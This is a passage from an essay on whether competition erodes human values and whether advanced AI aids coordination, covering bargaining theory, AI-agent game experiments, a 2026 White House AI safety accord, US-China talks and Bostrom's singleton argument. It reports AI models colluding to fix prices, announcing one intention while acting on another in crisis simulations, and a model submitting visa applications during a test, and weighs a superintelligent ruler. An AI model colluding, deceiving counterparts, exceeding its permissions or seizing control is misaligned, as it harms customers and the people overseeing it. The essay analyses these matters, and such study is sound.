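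### Friendship and enemies

Several readers of Millidge's talk replied that useful cooperation is not friendship. A friend cares about you for your own sake, whereas a useful ally leaves once the alliance no longer benefits them. Agents can easily drop habits they learned because those habits work. One reader recalled asking his parents for lifts as a child, a habit that vanished almost as soon as it stopped being useful.

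Human affection also evolved because it was useful, so a useful origin doesn't make affection false. But it evolved in creatures that could neither predict its benefits nor remove it when it became inconvenient. A parent does not stop loving a child who turns out to be expensive to raise. Alexander fears that a software mind able to edit itself might keep the cooperation and delete the love. Another reader compared a society of such minds to a world of corporations, which can make agreements and earn reputations but nobody values for their own sake.

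Competition between groups also favors hostility towards outsiders. In 2007 Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles showed in a simulation that generosity towards one's own group and aggression towards others could evolve together, though neither did well alone. Turkana norms forbid stealing cattle from any of the nearly one million other Turkana but encourage raids on other peoples. In one Turkana area, according to Handley and Mathew, such raids cause half of all deaths among adult men. The norms persist even though the elders periodically try to negotiate peace and the herders know well how much harm the raids do them.

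A group can also win without happy members. The body's cells are among the most successful cooperators in nature, yet each lives or dies as the body requires. Art might survive competition between groups better than freedom does in some cases, because singing and dancing together bind people to a group, and American communes with costly rituals have tended to last longer. That advantage doesn't protect a painter who works alone or mocks the group.

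Competition between groups can preserve cooperation within them as long as that cooperation helps them win. It does much less to keep peace among the largest groups, because together they face no outside rival. A clan that ruins itself through infighting loses its land to better-organized neighbours, but if the great powers ruined each other, nobody would be left to take their place.

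## Whether advanced AI helps or hinders coordination

Great powers have no government above them, so their agreements last only if they can make each other keep them. Rival AI companies in different countries are in much the same position. Alexander thinks the internet helps people coordinate, but that a superintelligence could overpower any agreement. He also worries that people are building systems for making sales that nobody can trace or stop, and expects them to regret it after too many disasters with engineered germs or nuclear weapons.

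Whether AI strengthens this brake depends on why agreements fail now. The best-known answer comes from the study of war.

### Why rivals fight when a deal would be better

In a 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight. Two rivals who knew how a war would end could agree on a similar settlement beforehand and avoid the losses of fighting.

Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100. The challenger would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would cost each side 10. On average, war leaves the challenger with 50 and the defender with 30. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives the challenger between 50 and 70.

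Fearon's first main obstacle is private information. Suppose the challenger's chance of winning is either 60% or 90%, and only the challenger knows which. A strong challenger expects 80 from war and will accept nothing less. If the defender offers 80, it gets peace and keeps 20. If it offers 50, a weak challenger accepts and the defender keeps 50, but a strong challenger attacks and the defender ends up with nothing on average. A defender who thinks the challenger is 70% likely to be weak expects 35 from the low offer, more than the 20 it would keep by offering 80, so it offers 50, and war follows 30% of the time. The strong challenger can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak one would make the same announcement. Showing its war plans might convince the defender, but could also ruin the plans.

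The other obstacle is that rivals may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose both sides know that the challenger's chance of winning a war is 60% this year and will be 90% next year, when a new weapon is ready. Next year the challenger will refuse any split that gives it less than 80, leaving the defender at most 20. War now is worth 30 to the defender, so it attacks. Both would rather keep a 60–40 split forever than fight, but the challenger will have no reason to honour that promise once it has the weapon. If we ignore what the land yields in the meantime, any shift of more than 20 percentage points makes the defender attack, because the two sides together lose 20 by fighting.

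Fearon also considered disputes over things that can't be divided, but thought them less important because one side can usually pay the other. His two main obstacles to agreement, hidden information and promises that others can't trust, apply well beyond war. For example, an AI company hides how far ahead it is, and can't easily convince rivals that it won't use a decisive lead once it has one.

### Cheaper bargaining

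AI could at least make it cheaper to look for a deal. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that polluters and the people they harm would bargain their way to an efficient outcome if bargaining cost nothing. In practice, bargaining can be expensive. If each of the thousand fish farmers spent 100 hours on a contract, at $50 an hour, it would cost each farmer $5,000, or seven months of profit from a clean lake.

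Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect software agents that act for people to reduce the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. The agents could also make it cheaper to find out what people want, check who they are and enforce contracts. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025), presenting the same work, point out that many of these costs are wages, which AI may cut radically.

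But easier bargaining can also create new races. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work and 100 jobs are open. If each person applies for ten jobs, each job gets 100 applications on average. If everyone's agent applies for every job, each job gets 1,000 applications, but there are still only 100 jobs. Shahidi and colleagues expect this kind of congestion, and also expect agents to obscure prices. They leave the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

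Lower costs also would not have persuaded Mike, the farmer who understood the first pact on the lake but stayed out because he earned more outside it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) is therefore right to stress that the outcome depends on the institutions people build for these agents. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) similarly warns that the same technology can help people widely under some institutions but mainly enrich those who control the rules of exchange under others.

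AI may be more useful as a mediator. A 2024 article in *Science* by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues describes a system that reads the opinions of a small group and drafts a statement the members might all support. In tests with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups ended up less divided. But the participants were discussing public questions and didn't have to give anything up afterwards.

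### Checking promises and keeping them

A mediator that can keep secrets would address the problem of private information directly. In Fearon's example, an AI system could read the challenger's war plans, tell the defender only that the challenger has a 90% chance of winning, and erase everything else. In January 2025, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed using trusted AI models in roughly this way when a calculation on secret data is too complicated for cryptography. Both countries would have to trust the AI system, and the challenger could still show it false plans.

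Inspectors for a treaty that limits AI itself could start with the chips. Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that chips used for large training runs should occasionally save a snapshot of the model. Inspectors would then check whether the snapshots fit the developer's account of what it trained. They could examine a sample of the chips. If 1% of a country's chips were breaking the rules, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. The scheme works only for chips the inspectors know about, and better algorithms may let a cheat use fewer chips.

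Verification doesn't solve the problem of commitment, because the defender may see the new weapon being built but be unable to stop its use. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, lists strong coordination among many parties as one of three conditions that could prevent competition from producing a future almost nobody would have chosen. He suggests that advanced lie detection might help, and that very capable AI could enforce rules without ageing or changing its goals. If such a system controlled the new weapon, the defender could believe the challenger's promises about its use, provided the defender was sure that the challenger couldn't reprogram the system.

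Programs can also make commitments to each other. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. One such program stays silent if the other is an exact copy of it and confesses otherwise. If both players submit this program, both stay silent and get the reward R. A player who submits anything else faces a confession and gets P at best, so neither gains by switching. These programs cooperate in a single round, whereas the farmers on the lake needed both patience and the prospect of meeting again.

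In 2025, Savir Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs for games of this kind. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, while others were deceptive or maximized only their own payoff. A short program is easy to inspect, but a language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet tell from them what it will do in every situation. Each player also has to know that the program it reads is the one the other player will run.

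Binding commitments can make bargaining worse, too. In the dispute over land, the challenger could program its army to attack unless it receives 69. That leaves the defender 31, slightly more than war would, so the defender should give in. But the defender could program its own army to fight unless it keeps 49. If both do this before either learns of the other's threat, they go to war because their demands add up to 118 and the land is worth only 100. Commitment therefore helps only if the parties can agree on what to commit to.

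### Speed, numbers and forgery

Institutions also need time to act. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) notes that AI agents can respond in milliseconds, while people take minutes or days to decide. In a simulated market that Microsoft researchers described in November 2025, AI agents shopping on behalf of customers tended to accept the first offer. Answering quickly gave sellers an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality, so a seller that took time to check its product would have lost sales.

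Rules can work at the speed of automated systems if people write them in advance. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Prices in one important futures market began to recover after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. The exchange could do this because every order passed through its computers, but two armies that rely on AI have no shared system that could pause them both.

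*Beyond the Sum* also points out that people can create or delete agents instantly. That helps a market meet a sudden rise in demand, but makes it harder to know how many parties an agreement has. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements clearly define who may use a shared resource. Agents that are easy to copy undermine any rule that gives each user one share or one vote. People could pose as many participants even without modern AI. In 2017, the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake.

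An agreement depends on people believing the evidence about who has kept or broken it. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Forged evidence could make a country that kept an agreement appear to have broken it, and a country that did break it could dismiss genuine evidence as forged. An accidental filter breakdown could end the pact on the lake, and so could a good forgery, even if every filter were working.

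### Agreements against everyone else

AI agents may also coordinate in ways that harm others. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported a simulation in which models ran competing vending machines, with instructions to do whatever it took to make money. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three competitors to fix prices. The agreement solved the sellers' collective action problem at their customers' expense. It also weakened the third of Alexander's brakes, because sellers who agree on prices have less need to please customers.

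Simpler software seems to have reduced competition in real markets. In a 2024 article, Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that adopted automatic pricing. Profit margins rose at stations with competitors, but not at stations without any. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both used the software. The researchers had to infer which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how they set prices, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the software reduced competition.

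A very unequal balance of power creates a different problem, because a peaceful deal still exists but does very little for the weaker side. If AI gives the challenger a 99% chance of winning and cuts its cost of fighting to 1, it can expect 98 from a war, so it would accept no peaceful split that leaves the defender more than 2. This is a more exact version of Alexander's worry about force. A superintelligence might agree to terms with people, but it would have little reason to offer good ones, and if its power were still growing, people could not count on those terms for long.

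### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave in such situations, and the results vary a great deal. In a 2026 study, Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models could announce one intention and act on another, and sometimes did. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose to surrender or give the other side what it wanted. However, no real lives were at stake, and the models may have been imitating war stories in their training data. The result is a reason not to let these models run a crisis, but it is weak evidence of how often governments with AI advisers would fail to reach a deal.

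*GT-HarmBench*, also from 2026, tested 15 models on 2,009 high-stakes situations built on games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The models chose the action best for everyone in 62% of cases. Interventions drawn from game theory improved this share by up to 18%, so the rules around a model affect its choices as well as its character does.

Better reasoning doesn't necessarily help AI models cooperate. Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado reported in 2025 on a game in which each player could keep 100 points or put them into a pool, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. In a group of four, a player who contributes gets back only 50 of the 100 points, but the others gain 150 between them. An OpenAI model without special training in reasoning contributed 96% of the time. One trained to reason at length contributed only 20% of the time, presumably because its reasoning led to the conclusion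 that a player ends up with more points by keeping them. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned fewer points in total.

Punishment solves this problem on the lake, but it does not always do so among AI models. In a 2025 experiment by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, models chose between a group whose members could pay to punish or reward each other and a group without such powers. In an earlier experiment with people, nearly everyone eventually moved to the group with punishments. Some ordinary models sustained high cooperation, but OpenAI's o1 reasoning models often failed to.

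Another 2025 study, by Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, tested whether models respond to the chance of meeting again. They entered models from three companies in repeated prisoner's dilemmas that could end after any round. With the usual payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), a grim trigger strategy sustains cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 50%. When the chance was only 25%, Google's Gemini almost stopped cooperating, in line with the theory. OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did badly because others exploited them. Selection would therefore have eliminated OpenAI's models, although a population made up entirely of them would have done very well.

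Earlier work suggests that models also find it hard to manage shared resources. In GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. They can therefore catch 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely, but catching 20 each empties the lake at once. The best of 15 models kept its shared resources going for a year in fewer than 54% of runs. Letting the copies talk to each other helped, and so did prompting them to consider what would happen if everybody fished as much as they did. These models are now very old. A current one would have no trouble with the arithmetic, but whether it would leave enough fish for the others depends on its goals.

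Ostrom's villagers made their own rules, but the agents in these experiments had to accept the researchers' rules about who could take part, how cheating was detected and which punishments were allowed. People building real institutions have to agree on such rules, pay somebody to enforce them, and change them when they stop working. The experiments show which habits AI agents might bring to an institution, but most don't test whether the agents could build one.

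### The White House accord

AI companies are now trying to build one for themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed a two-page agreement with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for four layers of protection:

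1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and afterwards.
2. An internal team that checks those controls.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord suggests that governments may eventually turn these measures into law, but it imposes no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

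The government has since put some pressure on the companies. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that a government task force took its first action after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. The task force also told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

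The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies accepted those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to convene the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The pledges remain voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls the accord "nonbinding".

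Six companies that meet regularly have a better chance of cooperating than a thousand fish farmers. The auditors could also help by reducing private information, which makes each company suspect its rivals of cutting corners. But under the accord, the auditors report to the board of the company that hired them, so rivals will learn the findings only if someone shares them.

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, much as American drivers favour garages that pass their cars. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy at polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in a study published in 2013. They randomly selected some of the factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and checked some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and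 the factories reduced their pollution. The accord would be much stronger if the White House, or the six companies together, chose and paid the auditors in this way.

Hiring an auditor is cheap for companies of this size, so meeting the December deadline will not show that the accord binds anyone. Better evidence would be a company holding back a profitable model because its auditor objected, while a rival released one. Another sign would be a real penalty for a company that ignored its auditor, such as the loss of government contracts. For comparison, the European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue on companies that break its rules for general-purpose models, or up to $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

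### The United States and China

No Chinese company signed the accord, so even perfect compliance would leave the American companies in a race with Chinese ones. The American and Chinese governments made a modest start on coordination after a summit in Washington in September 2026, agreeing to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating.

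A channel for reporting AI incidents is useful even between rivals who don't trust each other. If one country's AI system accidentally breaks into another's network, a quick warning from the first country may keep the second from treating it as an attack. Embarrassing warnings would be the most convincing, since a country has little reason to invent a failure of its own.

In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on minimum safeguards, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A worldwide agreement looks further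 off. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at the same meeting Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

The most specific promise concerns war. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that AI should never launch a major military action without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a statement by Xi and President Biden in November 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. Neither country can easily check that the other is complying, because an attack approved by an officer looks the same to the other side as one ordered by a machine. But each has its own reason to comply, since neither wants a software error to start a war.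 Like the American decision to give up CFCs, the promise may last because keeping it requires little sacrifice. That could change if waiting for human approval became a serious disadvantage in battle.

In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent argued that American companies had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In Fearon's terms, both governments expect the balance of power to shift, and neither can credibly promise how it will behave if it gets far ahead. Talks and warning channels can reduce misunderstandings, but they don't solve that problem. The two countries would come closer to solving it if they let each other's inspectors count their chips, or if one delayed a system it badly wanted because the other had agreed to do the same.

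## Whether only a single superintelligence could preserve values

The United States and China struggle to trust each other's promises because no authority above them can enforce a deal. Alexander wants to create such an authority, and writes that the only way to stop competition from eroding human values is to install a Gardener over the whole universe. He is claiming both that nothing less than a single ruling power would work and that this power would have to be a superintelligence. Bostrom had argued for the first claim ten years earlier, but not for the second.

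### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues that evolution's encouraging record, from single cells to people who write music, is little reason to trust it to lead somewhere good. Even if life died out early on 999 of every 1,000 planets where it began, anyone able to look back would be living on one of the lucky planets and would see the same record.

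Bostrom describes two ways in which evolution could keep producing more intelligent systems and still lose everything people care about. In the first, people exist as software and rent more and more of their thinking from specialists, starting with accounting and ending with decision-making. More efficient rivals displace those who insist on thinking for themselves, and eventually nobody may be conscious. In the second, workers remain conscious but spend every moment on drab, repetitive tasks. Bostrom calls minds that still enjoy things for their own sake "eudaemonic", and their rivals "fitness-maximizers".

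Bostrom doubts that art would survive for long as a way of showing off. Writing poems might show that a mind has energy to spare, much as growing a huge tail shows that a peacock is healthy. But much display in nature serves to attract mates, which software that copies itself doesn't need. An auditor who inspected a mind directly could also report on its qualities using fewer resources than the mind would need to show them through a poem. Display can also be pure waste, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth.

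One remedy would be to stop fitness-maximizers from arising. Advanced technology could almost eliminate copying errors, but a mind might still become a fitness-maximizer by learning or combining with other minds. Some people alive today would also gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Bostrom therefore prefers to change which minds do best, for instance by taxing outsourced thinking and subsidizing eudaemonic minds.

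Such a tax could be tiny. Suppose fitness-maximizers own nine-tenths of a country's wealth and eudaemonic minds own the rest. The fitness-maximizers' wealth grows by 10% a year and the eudaemonic minds' wealth by 8%. A yearly levy of 0.2% on the fitness-maximizers' wealth would pay for a 1.8% subsidy on the eudaemonic minds' wealth. Both would then grow by 9.8%, so the eudaemonic minds would keep their share forever.

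A rival country of pure fitness-maximizers, with no levy, would grow faster, at 10% a year. After about 380 years, the country with the levy would be half its former size relative to the rival. If software minds lived and traded a thousand times as fast as people, this would take less than five months. A country that suppresses selection at home therefore still faces it in competition with other countries, and Bostrom concludes that only a power with no outside competitors could suppress it permanently.

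Bostrom considers one way eudaemonic minds might survive without such a power. In a war over resources, the two kinds of mind would not necessarily be on opposite sides. If minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some eudaemonic ones might join the winning side on good terms, and their allies could never betray them. But he thinks war is a wasteful and risky way to secure their survival, and that the victorious alliance would itself be a singleton.

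His conclusion is also conditional. He claims that if evolution leads to either of his two bad endings, a singleton would be the way to avoid it, but he doesn't claim to know that evolution leads there.

### What counts as a singleton

According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a singleton must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it must control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

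A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, but it could also be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers or even a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people followed the code and could recognize those who didn't, everyone else would have a selfish reason to join, much as countries joined the ozone treaty to keep their export markets.

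The definition of a singleton is so broad that it includes any arrangement that could hold back destructive competition everywhere and forever, even a very good treaty. This makes the first claim almost true by definition. But the definition doesn't support Alexander's second claim, because a superintelligence is only one of the possible singletons Bostrom lists.

Bostrom thinks some kind of singleton will probably form eventually. He points to a long trend from bands of hunters to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. Assadi discusses the same trend but notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would exist for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can still support life.

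### Three ways to avoid a future nobody chose

Assadi asks what could prevent an "evolutionary future", in which competition produces a world that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming is his historical example. The first farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they won fights over territory.

He names three conditions, any of which might be enough:

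1. A world government bans practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants.
2. Independent powers coordinate well enough to do the same.
3. Defence is so much stronger than attack that a community can ignore its competitors.

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

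Assadi doesn't recommend particular numbers. Purely as an illustration, take 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The product is 0.21, so somebody who accepted these figures should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 21% or more. It could well be more, because a world government might exist and still do nothing about competition. (Assadi's calculation assumes that people don't die out first. With a 10% chance of extinction, the minimum would fall to about 19%.)

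If the three chances are equal, each must be under about 22% for the minimum to fall below 1%. A minimum that low requires a good deal of confidence in all three of world government, coordination and defence, or near-certainty about one of them. This supports Assadi's main point that nobody should dismiss the danger.

The same figures count against Alexander's claim that only a single superintelligence could preserve values. They imply a 79% chance that at least one condition holds. Most of that chance, 49 points, comes from coordination or defence without a world government, and the other 30 points come from world government. But a strong enough alliance would still be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and Assadi admits that the line between the first two conditions is blurred, so only defence clearly works without a singleton.

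An evolutionary future also need not be bad. Assadi defines the term by what people would have chosen beforehand, which leaves open how good or bad the result would be. Few people descended from farmers would now choose to go back to foraging. Alexander's argument depends on the stronger claim that competition would destroy nearly everything of value.

### How long a garden wall can last

Alexander argues against relying on defence because a walled garden must eventually give in to outsiders, copy them, or spend more and more on its wall.

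A rough calculation shows when he is right. Suppose an attacker must outspend the defender by three to one to win, and the outsiders have an economy ten times as large as the garden's and could spend 5% of it on an attack. The garden then has to spend about 17% of its income on defence. If the outsiders' economy grows by one percentage point a year more than the garden's, this share doubles every 70 years and reaches the garden's whole income after about 180. The three-to-one advantage therefore delays the garden's defeat but can't prevent it if the outsiders keep growing faster.

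Defence could last if it were nearly absolute, or if the outsiders ran out of room to grow. Assadi mentions that in tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. Until then, a community that wanted a gentle life might have to compete hard and wait, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do. Assadi is unsure whether people would be willing to do that.

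The sea kept farmers away from the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean until navigation improved, and some of the islanders still live by hunting and gathering. Indian law now protects the most isolated group, the Sentinelese, by forbidding anyone to go within five nautical miles of their island. Their way of life has survived the loss of its natural barrier because a far stronger neighbour chooses to leave them alone.

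North Korea is a much grimmer case. Assadi puts its economy at about a twentieth of South Korea's, but it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. A very uncompetitive system has therefore survived for decades next to a rich one. This is evidence against the claim that rivals always overrun those who fall behind, though it doesn't make walls look desirable.

### Whether one AI will pull far ahead

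Alexander's plan depends on one self-improving machine leaving every rival behind. So far, the leading AI companies have stayed close together through 2026. In January, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored 50, 49 and 48 on an index combining many tests. In September, Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the index, gave both Anthropic and OpenAI 53. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic at 58, OpenAI at 57 and Google at 50. Three weeks later a Google model scored 60, but Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had already overtaken it and trailed only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

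The firm changed its tests during the year, so the scores show who was ahead at each date but not how fast anyone improved. The ranking also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields that include chip design and AI self-improvement. All of these models have been released, and a company may have a much stronger one that it has not released.

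A small lead could grow if AI did the research that improves AI. In a 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explained that this depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. If r is above 1 and AI does all the research, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and a leader's advantage shrinks. They thought r could well be above 1 but were very uncertain.

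If r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold improvement would take about 26 months. The table shows how large the leader's advantage would be over a rival one month behind.

| Leader's improvement so far | Leader's advantage over the rival |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 times |
| A thousandfold | 2.4 times |
| A millionfold | nearly 90 times |

A month's lead therefore becomes overwhelming only if software can improve enormously before it reaches a limit. Three other assumptions in the model favour a single winner: that the rival learns nothing from the leader, that no government steps in, and that a shortage of chips for experiments slows nobody down.

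AI does not yet seem to do all of this research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But a model can speed up research a great deal without replacing an employee, and Amodei probably would not propose a waiting period before a new model helps build the next one if that help were worth little.

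Even a large lead might not be enough to rule the world. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. But Britain grew about 17-fold relative to everyone else, and the same relative growth from 15% would give a country about 76%. A rival with nuclear weapons might hold out with far less than the remaining 24%.

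Alexander expects disaster if several machines take off together, as they might in a close race. But a close race also weakens his case for relying on a Gardener, since the conditions that would let one take power may never arise. It also leaves a handful of leading developers and governments, and small groups reach agreement more easily than large ones.

### What a singleton could cost

If a singleton goes wrong, everyone suffers at once. If ten independent states each have a one in ten chance of becoming a tyranny, on average one will, and the other nine can take in its refugees. A single world state with the same odds puts the same share of humanity under tyranny on average, but if it fails, no outside state can help.

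Bostrom lists ways that rivals can correct a failing state. They may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and its neighbours' technology and example may reach those who stay. Roughly three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. They would have had no other state to move to under a world government of the same kind.

The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, adds that the leaders of a worldwide totalitarian state would have no rival to keep up with, so they could let it stagnate. Avoiding all change would be easier for them than working out which changes threaten them. Hanson suspects that even a well-meaning world government would slowly decline without competition, as old firms and legal systems do.

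A superintelligence could make such a regime permanent. Assadi explains that an AI might preserve values better than people can because it never ages, it can correct errors in its stored information, and its owners could reset it if its goals drifted. The same features would also preserve mistaken values. If people in 1700 had built a Gardener to enforce the values of their time, it might still be protecting slavery.

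Carlsmith argues that Alexander calls the choice between tyranny and uncontrolled competition a hard problem but ends up accepting a substantial risk of a tyrant like Stalin. Carlsmith finds Alexander's plan uncomfortably similar to what it is supposed to prevent. People fear an AI that tries to rule the universe for its own purposes, and the Gardener would rule it for human purposes. If the only difference is whose values win, he thinks people should remember why they distrust anyone who seeks that much power. Attempts to plan whole economies or design perfect cities have often gone badly, and societies have developed individual rights and checks on power partly in response.

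Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of restraint on competition, at least from locust-like agents that value growth for its own sake. But whoever imposed the restraint would need great foresight, and would have to control conflicts within their own ranks and stop values from drifting without also stopping people from learning. They might also end up with a much worse system of control than they intended.

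### The Gardener's supporters

A world government, like any king, would depend on generals and officials who could replace it. It would have no foreign enemies, but its ministers would still compete for office, and those willing to sacrifice the public good for power would have an advantage.

The best reason to prefer a machine is that a Gardener with its own robots and factories would need no generals, so it would not have to buy anyone's loyalty. But generals also limit what a ruler can do because they can refuse orders, and nobody could disobey the Gardener if it turned out to have the wrong values.

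The Gardener would also need engineers, investors and governments to build it, and each would have a reason to shape its goals. The competition that Alexander wants to end would therefore influence the Gardener's values. A company that took time to consider carefully which values to give it might be overtaken by a competitor that didn't.

Rivals could try to build a single superintelligence together, so that no faction chose its values alone, but they would then have to trust the shared code. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote software to check whether an object was a nuclear warhead, and tried to hide a flaw in it from expert judges. In the winning entry, a small change in how much data the program compared let an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead. A country could have used this trick to get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. A flaw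 in a superintelligence would probably be easier to hide, because a superintelligence is much harder to inspect.

Competition could start again inside the Gardener too. Signals take years to reach even the nearest stars, so it would have to govern distant places through copies of itself or other agents. If some of those agents came to value their own growth, selection would favour them. Bostrom suggests giving every colonizer a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on to its successors. He adds that the singleton could put off settling space until it knew how to do this reliably. That seems sensible, and a singleton could wait because nobody else would be racing it.

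### A gardener or a referee

Alexander's Gardener would optimize the universe for human values, which is far more than his argument requires. Bostrom describes a superintelligent singleton that the people living under it would hardly notice. It would enforce a few background rules, such as a guarantee of security, and leave people to pursue their own goals. It might encourage different kinds of society so that each could learn from the others' mistakes.

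A referee of this kind would avoid some of these drawbacks. It would need only a short list of things that no competitor may do, not a complete theory of human values. People have experience with such lists. Carlsmith, despite his worries about control, thinks building biological weapons in a basement should be illegal, and that if the same reasoning applies to AI, people should follow it there too.

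Even a short list of rules could be hard to enforce. The enforcer would have to be stronger than any alliance of those it governed, and would need to watch them closely enough to stop a destructive competitor before it spread. With that much power, it could go beyond the rules and shape society as it chose.
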